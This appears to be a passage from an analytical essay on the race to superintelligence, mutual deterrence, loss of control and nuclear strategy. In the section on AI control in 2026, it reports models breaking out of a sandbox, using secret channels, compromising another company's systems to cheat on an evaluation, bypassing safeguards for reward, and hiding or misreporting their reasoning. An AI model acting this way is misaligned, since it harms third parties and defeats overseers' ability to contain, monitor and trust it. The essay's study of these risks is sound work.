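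As a small first step in that direction, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei considers the American lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions and supports three bills aimed at restraining China.

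Others treat winning only as a fallback. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks the country should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and should then go as slowly as it can without losing.

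### Why the winner needs alignment

A state gains nothing by building superintelligence first if it cannot control it. Advocates of a race therefore treat safety work as part of the race, and a lead over rivals as time to do that work.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how a government might weigh the risks. In their example, the United States is close to superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds, even though losing control would threaten human survival.

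Hendrycks and colleagues compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton was asked what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, he set the limit at three in a million.

The example leaves out the danger of attack. Suppose that building also brings a chance w of a war as ruinous as the other two outcomes. The United States then avoids disaster with probability 0.9 × (1 − w), compared with 0.8 if it holds back. Building is the better choice if w is below about 11 per cent. If its researchers solve alignment completely, the limit rises to 20 per cent. Better alignment would therefore make the leader willing to run a greater risk of war, while a rival that mainly feared domination would have at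 least as much reason to start one.

A longer lead can do more to improve safety. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has.

A longer lead is also dangerous because China could see it as a closing window, as Bauschard puts it. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. A lead long enough to make the system safe would probably also alarm Beijing the most.

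### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman base their objection on the advocates' premises. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring dominance, and ask what a race would then be like.

The first premise is that superintelligence gives the state that builds it a decisive military advantage. This requires a very rapid leap in capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It also requires a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second premise is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Without this second premise, neither side would have a reason to race.

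Under both premises, China knows what superintelligence would do to its nuclear deterrent and puts survival first, so it must see an American project as a threat to its existence. Phrases such as "robust military superiority" would confirm this view. An all-out attack on the United States would be suicidal, but Chinese leaders might judge that they could keep a limited one from escalating. They would have to act before the system was finished, because afterwards they could no longer deter anyone. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which states that fall behind regularly end up in direct military conflict.

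Better security does not let the United States keep its lead safely. If foreign spies can steal the research, China can use it to erase that lead. The Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy. If security does stop the spies, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of great-power war, and find each of them wanting:

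1. Its rivals have not understood what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and there is no need to race against them.
2. It can hide how far it has got. But energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
3. Its rivals believe they can win. But then the race is dangerously close, and the time that a lead was supposed to provide for safety is gone.

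Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its system, it would face a danger at home. Whoever gave a controlled superintelligence its orders, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Amodei has a similar worry about AI companies. Aligning the system with its operator's intent may be enough to win the race, but it would not protect the democracy that the race was supposed to defend. Katzke and Futerman argue that the system would therefore need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

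This problem arises only for people who accept both premises. Someone who expects AI to bring a useful but limited advantage can support staying ahead of China without implying that China must attack. But they also have much less reason to hurry or to accept a high risk of losing control.

### Escalation when control holds

Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a chart of the possible outcomes of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They imagine the project as a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals.

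*Superintelligence Strategy* describes one path through its chart to the outcome labeled "Escalation". The American project outpaces China's without being sabotaged. It begins an intelligence recursion and keeps control throughout, but achieves neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Although the global balance of power hardly shifts, Beijing condemns the attempt as a bid for strategic monopoly and a severe escalation.

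In this case, China reacts to what the United States tried to do, even though nothing has gone wrong with the AI and China has not lost much. Evidence that the recursion had stayed under control would not ease that reaction, and might make the project look more deliberate.

Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and human extinction the worst foreseeable one. They don't assign probabilities to the paths, so "typical" is their judgement. The path they describe is also open to question. If the project failed and left the balance of power intact, Chinese leaders could protest loudly and still see no reason to risk a war, though they would have more to fear from a second attempt.

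### Hardening, secrecy and retaliation

Katzke and Futerman's list of ways to race without war leaves out a fourth possibility. A rival might understand the danger and know it was losing, yet hold back because it expected an attack to fail or feared the response.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that aims at this result. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects against attack, and make it hard for an enemy to tell how far they had got or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney do not choose between this strategy and a sabotage regime without agreed red lines. They call the strategy risky, but they do not think it obviously riskier than such a regime, and it would keep open the possibility of decisive victory. Accepting the regime could also lock in the present balance of power and rule out using AI to make the world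 more liberal and democratic.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical to harden data centres against attack. Defenders cannot currently protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long as normal, which would add several years and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Hackers and disloyal insiders would remain a danger. A rival could also attack during construction, or threaten something other than the AI project.

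These are rough estimates from opponents of the strategy, but the delay alone is a serious problem for a country whose lead is about six months. Still, imperfect defences are enough if they make an attacker doubt that sabotage is worth the risk, and a government that expected a race could start building them early.

Secrecy is also hard to combine with the threat of retaliation. To deter an attack, a government has to announce that it would treat damage to a particular project as grounds for war, which shows rivals how much the project matters. Katzke and Futerman add that strict isolation and surveillance may drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in one place makes a single attack more damaging. Secrecy also makes it harder for the project's owner to reassure others, because outsiders cannot examine a system they are not allowed to know about.

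How much the United States needs to win also depends on how easy AI projects are to sabotage. If sabotage is easy, the United States cannot count on finishing its own project, but it could stop a Chinese one without having a superintelligence. If projects are easy to defend, it may be able to finish, and finishing first may be the only way to keep China from building a superintelligence. The case for racing is therefore much stronger if sabotage does not work, but MAIM assumes that it does.

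### Whether both sides would rather hold back

Advocates can still say that a race is inevitable, however dangerous. This view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back too.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Then:

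Holding back is worth 10 × p

Racing is worth 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance with an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If it were 9, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would not race. If it were 12, racing would always be better and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because a lone racer would have to avoid war, keep control of its system and preserve its own form of government. Advocates of a race are in effect claiming that the value is higher.

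Progress in alignment would support the claim that a rival's controlled superintelligence is a threat. It would reduce the danger of a state losing control of its own system, and a state that was certain its system would obey would have less reason to hold back. Its rival could realize this and would then have less reason to trust it.

Trust also depends on how each side describes the other. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and both end up less safe. A freelance policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after language such as "grave danger". The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits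 of a coalition of democracies* objects more broadly that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance cannot be limited to one coalition.

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, partly answers this criticism, though he warns that verifying compliance will be hard. He also wants to keep the export controls that preserve the American lead. China would therefore have to accept limits on AI while the United States worked to keep it behind.

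## The case that no state would keep control

Some researchers think that no government will control superintelligence, at least if it is built soon. They disagree with advocates of a race, who hope that the right government will control it, and with *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, which assumes that some government might. On their view, states should not plan for a controlled superintelligence, and it hardly matters who wins the race.

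The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, takes this position. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI sees nothing that would stop AI at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones, and thinks this would be lethal.

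The claim about wrong goals matters most for MAIM, because a state could use a superintelligence that had the right goals. Barnett and Scher support the claim by arguing that AI researchers have little or no understanding of how their systems work and no robust way to steer them. They call loss of control the default outcome of near-term superintelligence, but they do not claim that control will always be impossible. They want a global halt to last until researchers have good grounds for confidence, which could take decades.

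Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, goes further in *Control Inversion* (2025). He lists five things people must be able to do to have "meaningful human control" of an AI: understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He considers this level of control over a superintelligence essentially unattainable. One of his arguments is that control is adversarial. People would be trying to restrain something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and any initial restraints would eventually fail.

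That argument is strong if the system's aims conflict with those of its owners, but alignment is supposed to prevent that conflict. Aguirre argues that even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and complex for people to direct in any meaningful way. This would do little to reassure a rival government, because a superintelligence that faithfully advanced one country's interests would endanger other countries whether or not its owners understood what it was doing. The threat of domination would disappear only if the system turned against its owners or ignored them.

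The newsletter Import AI quotes Aguirre's conclusion that AI will "more and more absorb power" instead of giving it as a tool does, and that a race to superintelligence is therefore "ultimately self-defeating". In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he predicts a superintelligence "which we absolutely will not control". MIRI's claim is easier to defend because it depends on current methods, and better methods could make it false.

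### How close the MAIM paper comes

Hendrycks and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a "full-throttle intelligence recursion", even with the best existing safeguards.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives several reasons why no state would keep control of a recursion. Keeping control would require controlling the first generation of AIs, and present safeguards are only partly reliable. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and correcting it, but nobody can test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking a loss of control. There may also be only one chance, since people who had lost control could not go back to a safer version.

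Small risks of error could also compound. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its designers' intentions intact, the chance that the intentions would survive 50 generations would be about 61 per cent (0.99⁵⁰). At 95 per cent per generation, it would be about 8 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that nobody corrects an error.

Hendrycks and colleagues want people to make such corrections continually. They call control of a recursion a "wicked" problem, a term for open-ended problems in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Making today's AIs follow instructions is a tame problem, because researchers can define success and run experiments. Steering a population of rapidly changing AIs is more like keeping a large institution true to its mission. The safeguards would have to change along with the AIs, and people would have to keep looking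 for unforeseen failures.

If so, no single discovery would settle whether a state could control its recursion. A government might prove in March that its system was aligned and have a very different system by June. To reassure a rival, it would have to show that its way of supervising the process worked and would keep working.

Hendrycks and colleagues are still less certain than MIRI that a state would lose control. Their warning applies to a recursion run at full speed with existing safeguards. A state that paused to examine each generation might do better, though it would give up some of the speed that made recursion attractive. A state could also keep control during the recursion and lose it later, as its economy and armed forces came to depend on AI systems so heavily that it could no longer switch them off.

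### Control of AI systems in 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave some support to the pessimists. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky recounts in *We're all going to die?* (2026) that the models communicated over secret channels and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

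The models seem to have acted to raise a test score, not to gain power, so the incident is weak evidence that AI will try to take over. It is better evidence that containment can fail, because the developer tried to isolate the models and they still harmed another company's systems.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. More capable models are better at getting the reward without doing the task properly, and sometimes bypass safeguards to do so. The most advanced models also hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it, which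 makes them harder to monitor.

Some of those people think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

Anonymous accounts like these may over-represent the most worried employees. The models were also not superintelligent because, as Mills notes, they did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. The companies had not lost control in the sense used by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since they could still withhold the models and decide whether to train others.

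MIRI could reply that stronger systems will be harder to control, and that developers who struggle with current ones are not ready for superintelligence. That is a reasonable inference about the next few years, especially if progress is fast. But the failures of 2026 cannot show that control is impossible in principle. They came from particular training methods, and developers found at least some of them in tests, while there was still time to respond.

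Gunitsky reports that in September, China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping from sandboxes. The regulator's warning was about loss of control, but the minister's could apply equally to an AI that America controlled.

### Why the domination argument is still needed

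If a state that builds superintelligence would lose control of it by default, its rivals already have a reason to sabotage the project. It is not obvious why Hendrycks and colleagues also need the argument that a state that kept control could dominate its rivals.

Even if no state would keep control, some leaders may expect to and take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues write that, without coordination, whether states start a recursion depends on how likely they think they are to lose control. Under the "Better dead than Red" reasoning, officials might accept a 10 per cent risk, about 33,000 times the limit Compton set for the first atomic test. If three states each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27 per cent.

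Compton's limit was useful because physicists could calculate the danger, which they put below three in a million. Nobody can do the same for superintelligence. Gunitsky points out that there are no past cases from which to work out the odds, so a figure such as 10 per cent is someone's degree of confidence, not a measured frequency. A leader who wanted to go ahead could therefore find a respectable expert with a lower estimate.

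Hendrycks and colleagues place Compton's decision after Germany's defeat, when the race had become less pressing. But Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), dates the conversation to 1942, when he still feared a German bomb. He wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. If his memory was right, even people in a desperate race would sometimes rather lose than risk human extinction.

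Some AI leaders already work with much higher risks. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Gunitsky lists estimates of 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who both run companies that build frontier AI. People with these estimates have continued to build AI, although the estimates cover the danger from AI in general and each man may believe that his own company lowers it.

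Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns of a possible motive besides rivalry. Utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize total well-being, might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. But competition also seems to affect how much risk people accept. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those behind in the race were drawn towards the unsafe option. This is suggestive at best, because governments have more to lose than participants in an experiment and more advisers to restrain them.

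The more projects that could build superintelligence, the more likely it is that one will gamble on it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could not afford to build superintelligence today. But if only five could, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe to proceed, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would go ahead, most likely the one that most underestimated the danger.

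Leaders willing to gamble might build superintelligence despite the risk. A rival that expected the gamble to fail would already want to stop them, so their willingness to gamble does not by itself explain why the rival would need a second reason to interfere.

The second reason is needed to explain why a rival that expects the gamble to succeed would still feel threatened. Its scientists read much the same research as the leader's and may be just as confident that control is possible. The rival would then worry less about a disaster and more about being dominated. The same applies to a government that has never taken rogue AI seriously. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that many people find rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no danger to human survival. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether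 or not it escaped control.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore need the domination argument to predict sabotage by governments that disagree with them about loss of control. That argument also explains why a state would take the gamble, because few leaders would risk extinction for only a small advantage.

### Alignment and the shared interest in stopping

If every government expected to lose control of superintelligence, each would have a selfish reason not to build it, and none would give up a real advantage by agreeing to stop. Convincing progress in alignment could remove that shared reason, because a government that expected to keep control would again see an advantage in building it.

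Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a model that can test this reasoning. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers loss of control and other dangers such as misuse and war.

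When the other country is holding back, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c. If c is greater, mutual restraint is stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. But mutual acceleration is stable too, since a country that held back alone would suffer the same harm and be less likely to win.

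This example uses invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows what happens as better alignment lowers the shared loss.

| Shared cost c | Both hold back | One accelerates: its payoff / the other's | Both accelerate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 each | 50 / 10 | 30 each | Both hold back, or both accelerate |
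| 10 | 60 each | 70 / 30 | 50 each | Both accelerate |
| 0 | 60 each | 80 / 40 | 60 each | Both accelerate |

If progress in alignment cuts the loss from racing from 30 to 10, it removes the incentive to cooperate. Two countries that would have cooperated now race, and each gets 50 instead of 60. But two countries that would have raced anyway each get 50 instead of 30. In this example, the progress does more good than harm unless the countries had at least a two-thirds chance of cooperating without it.

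Greater danger therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China would need to agree that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, make the stronger claim that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the model, this holds only if the shared cost is high and each country expects the other to hold back.

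Economists have reached a similar result for companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever only if that risk is low. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when they hide their capabilities, and the same may be true of governments that develop AI in secret.

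Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so the country that comes second still benefits from the other's AGI. A government that feared domination would disagree. If B is −60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone doubles to 40, and even a shared loss of 30 is too small to make restraint stable. Two countries with a greater fear of domination would therefore need a greater fear of a common disaster before they could cooperate.

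MIRI would have another objection to the model, which assumes that development at a normal pace avoids the shared cost. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic at any pace. If both options led to the same disaster, its cost would cancel out when countries compared them, as it does in Tan's model. Countries that believed MIRI would need stopping development as a third option.

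Governments also have to recognize a danger before it can bring them together. Gunitsky draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who used the term "survival interdependence" to describe a world in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what others do, whether or not states realize it. Sears argued that treating such threats as matters of national security can make them worse. A government that took this approach might respond to the danger of superintelligence by trying harder to build it first.

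Alignment research can still be worthwhile. If governments would build superintelligence anyway, lowering the chance of extinction from 50 per cent to 5 per cent would be far more valuable than seeking an agreement they would never reach. But partial progress could increase the danger. Suppose a government will start a recursion only if it thinks the risk is below 20 per cent. If it correctly estimates the risk at 50 per cent, it holds off. If researchers reduce the risk to 15 per cent, it goes ahead, and the world faces a danger it would otherwise have avoided. The worst case is that research convinces the government the risk has fallen when it hasn't.

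A race set off by early success could also hinder later safety work. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety research. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

Better alignment may even intensify the rivalry. Gunitsky compares controlling AI to civilian control of an army. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the command, which protects them at home but weakens them against other states. He sees sandboxes and similar safety measures as the equivalent for AI, since they work by limiting what it can do. A state that trusted its AI could remove some of those limits and become a more formidable opponent. Nielsen also worries that much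 alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is not a complete strategy. If it succeeded and researchers eventually learned how to control superintelligence, the main reason for the halt would be gone, and governments would still have to agree on who could build one.

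## Whether sole control would bring decisive dominance

The domination argument assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. If it could not, the rival would have much less to fear from a system that worked as its owner intended.

The threat formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose a rival would lose 100 under a strategic monopoly but only 20 under subnuclear dominance, which would leave it safe from conquest. Let b be the rival's own estimate of the chance that sole control would bring the monopoly. Its expected loss if the builder keeps control is then

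D = 100 × b + 20 × (1 − b) = 20 + 80 × b

If the builder has solved alignment completely, the threat equals D. With the same threshold of 40, sabotage is worthwhile only if b is above 25 per cent. A rival that put b at 50 per cent would have a D of 60 and would still want to sabotage the aligned project. At 10 per cent, D would be 28, and convincing proof of alignment would remove the rival's reason for sabotage. The numbers are invented, but any rival that feels protected by its nuclear weapons is in a similar position to the friendly ally in the earlier table.

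### How a lead of months could grow

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They point out that the American lead is small, and they think a country that fell behind could steal the leader's models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Executives have commercial reasons to say such things, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state would be unwise to rest its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

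The reader who defended MAIM in a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article thought the two sides of the debate disagreed less than they seemed to, because the danger comes from the gap between the rivals' systems, not from how capable either one is. If both rivals were highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout the development of superintelligence, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. But when progress speeds up, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability.

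In an earlier example, the leader was three months ahead and the rival never began a recursion. If the rival instead begins an equally fast one when it reaches the leader's starting point, it starts three months after the leader. In those three months, the leader makes progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. Both then advance at ten times that pace, so the rival stays three months behind on the calendar but faces AI that is ahead by thirty months of progress at the old pace.

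If the rival has fewer chips and its recursion runs at only five times the ordinary pace, the gap keeps growing by five months of progress every month. But if both recursions run out of easy improvements after five years' worth of progress, the leader gets there in six months and the rival in nine, and the gap shrinks back to about three months of progress. The leader would then have had a large advantage for only part of a year. Whether that is long enough to dominate anyone depends on how quickly the leader can turn better AI into weapons, factories and armed forces.

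So a state with a controlled superintelligence would not gain the dominance MAIM is meant to prevent if its rival had one nearly as good. The two states might still frighten each other, as nuclear powers do, but neither could dictate terms. The commenter's condition that both be highly confident the gap will stay small is hard to meet, because a state that is three months behind today cannot easily know how much of an advantage those three months will give its rival next year.

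### How AI might undo nuclear deterrence

Even a state with a very wide lead in AI might not gain a strategic monopoly, because a weaker state could still destroy its cities. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a "secure second strike." To avoid retaliation, an attacker must destroy the other side's weapons before they launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

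Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might help find submarines, run a missile shield, and locate mobile launchers on land. They think it could also produce elaborate deceptions that leave the victim unsure what is happening. They add that a superintelligence might discover methods nobody has thought of, which is plausible but impossible to assess.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a commentary on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race, because the winner will not rule the world if other states can still deter it. If deterrence fails, the only state with usable nuclear weapons could demand tribute from the others or annex them.

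Goldstein and Salib cite Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligent AI would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, but they are unsure about it. Nuclear warheads are 1940s technology, and the missiles that carry them can work with 1950s electronics. The weapons are not on a network that hackers could enter, and physics limits how much of a submarine's noise can travel through churning seawater. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine that nothing is too hard for it.

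States would also react if they saw their deterrent weakening. Goldstein and Salib expect that some might let more people order a launch, so that killing one leader would not prevent retaliation. Others might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps telling them not to. Such measures would make a disarming attack less likely to work but an accidental nuclear war more likely. In the podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests, both of the Carnegie Endowment, similarly say that deterrence will probably survive AI, but that AI could set off arms races and leave leaders with dangerously little time to respond.

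### Why a disarming strike would be hard

The political scientist James Fearon gives the most detailed case against the premise in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He means his argument to cover everything from today's AI to superintelligence.

Fearon first objects to how people argue about AI. If a writer may credit AI with any power that physics allows, it could defeat every defence and no policy can help. The only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon compares this way of arguing to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along.

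He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or predict a choice that depends on chance. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, no superintelligence could know the result in advance. It would also struggle to forecast events that depend on vast amounts of information nobody has collected.

A disarming strike faces the last two limits. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and any hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended. In a simple calculation that is not Fearon's, an attacker who must destroy 200 weapons, with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent each, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, which leaves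 nearly one chance in five of retaliation. The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a single software fault could make them all fail.

Fearon particularly emphasizes the difficulty of testing. AI could learn to run a national air traffic system well because the system operates every day and mistakes show up. But a first strike happens once, against an enemy who has never been attacked in that way. AI could simulate the strike, but the simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check against real events, so the attacker could not tell whether its new forecasts were better than the old ones or badly misleading.

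This may be his strongest argument, because it does not require the strike to fail. Even if a superintelligence could disarm China, the American president would have only the system's assurance that it could, and would be risking American cities by relying on it. An aligned system should report its uncertainty honestly, which might discourage the attack, but a system that the president trusted too much could encourage it.

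The defender can also make its weapons harder to find at fairly low cost by multiplying decoys, moving its forces at random and hiding weapons in new places. Edward Geist of RAND, whom Fearon cites, goes further and argues that AI could not solve the problem at all. He argues that an attacker must combine readings from many sensors into one reliable picture of where every weapon is, and that enough deception makes this too complex for any computer.

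Hacking would not fully get around these physical problems, because it would disable a country's communications only temporarily. The attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government before communications are restored. Fearon expects nuclear powers to isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks and to protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

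### Why a perfect defence would be harder

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence faces even greater obstacles. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and an enemy can add missiles and decoys until the defence can no longer track them all.

A nuclear weapon also does not have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defences helped prompt this. If a near-perfect shield existed, other countries would have a strong incentive to find ways round it too, and the defender would have to block every one of those routes.

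The attacker has to be nearly perfect at finding the defender's weapons, destroying them and intercepting the rest, because the defender needs only a few to get through.

Fearon admits one exception, which is AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and the officers who control its weapons. He does not know what anyone could do about that, and he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

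Fearon's argument also depends on states having time to respond. Decoys, new submarines and isolated command systems take years to build, and he accepts that a state's politics and organizations would affect how fast it responds. A slow government facing a very fast recursion could be caught with an outdated arsenal. But the attacker would also have to build sensors across whole oceans and enough weapons to hit every target, and its rivals would probably notice some of this and respond. Fearon's conclusion that a disarming strike is unlikely seems sound for a well-prepared nuclear power with some warning, but less so for a state that has a small arsenal or faces a sudden leap in AI. China's arsenal is smaller than America's, so Beijing has more reason to worry than Washington.

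### What the loser of the race would lose

Fearon uses North Korea to show what even a modest nuclear arsenal can do. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and about 7 per cent as many as the United States, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but cannot safely invade it, and has failed to make it give up its weapons.

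Fearon concludes that a state could use AI to grow enormously rich without gaining the power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict with nuclear weapons to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government fighting for its survival would care a great deal.

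Nuclear deterrence protects a country's existence better than its influence. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. A state with far better AI might therefore win one proxy war after another. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would lose "the power to police the globe". For example, it probably could not make a believable nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

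For a great power, that would be a serious loss, though much smaller than losing its independence. It corresponds to the 20 in the example above, and MAIM's argument is weaker in that case. A government might race hard or spend heavily to keep its influence abroad, but it would have less reason to risk nuclear war over it. This offers little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons, though few of them could sabotage a superpower's AI project.

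Superiority in conventional war might also be incomplete. Fearon guesses that once several states have advanced AI, the technology will favour the defender, because attackers must cross open ground, where they would be exposed to better sensors and weapons. And if both sides' computer systems might contain many undetected intruders, neither side could be confident that a complicated operation would work.

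Subversion is harder to fit into Fearon's argument. Advocates of AGI have suggested that it could manipulate a rival's politics from within. He thinks it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. But division alone could bring down a government. Nuclear weapons are of little use against a slow campaign of persuasion, because there is no obvious moment to threaten retaliation and it may not be clear who is responsible. A regime that fears its own people could therefore feel threatened by a foreign superintelligence even if the regime's nuclear arsenal were secure.

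### Gradual and uneven arrival

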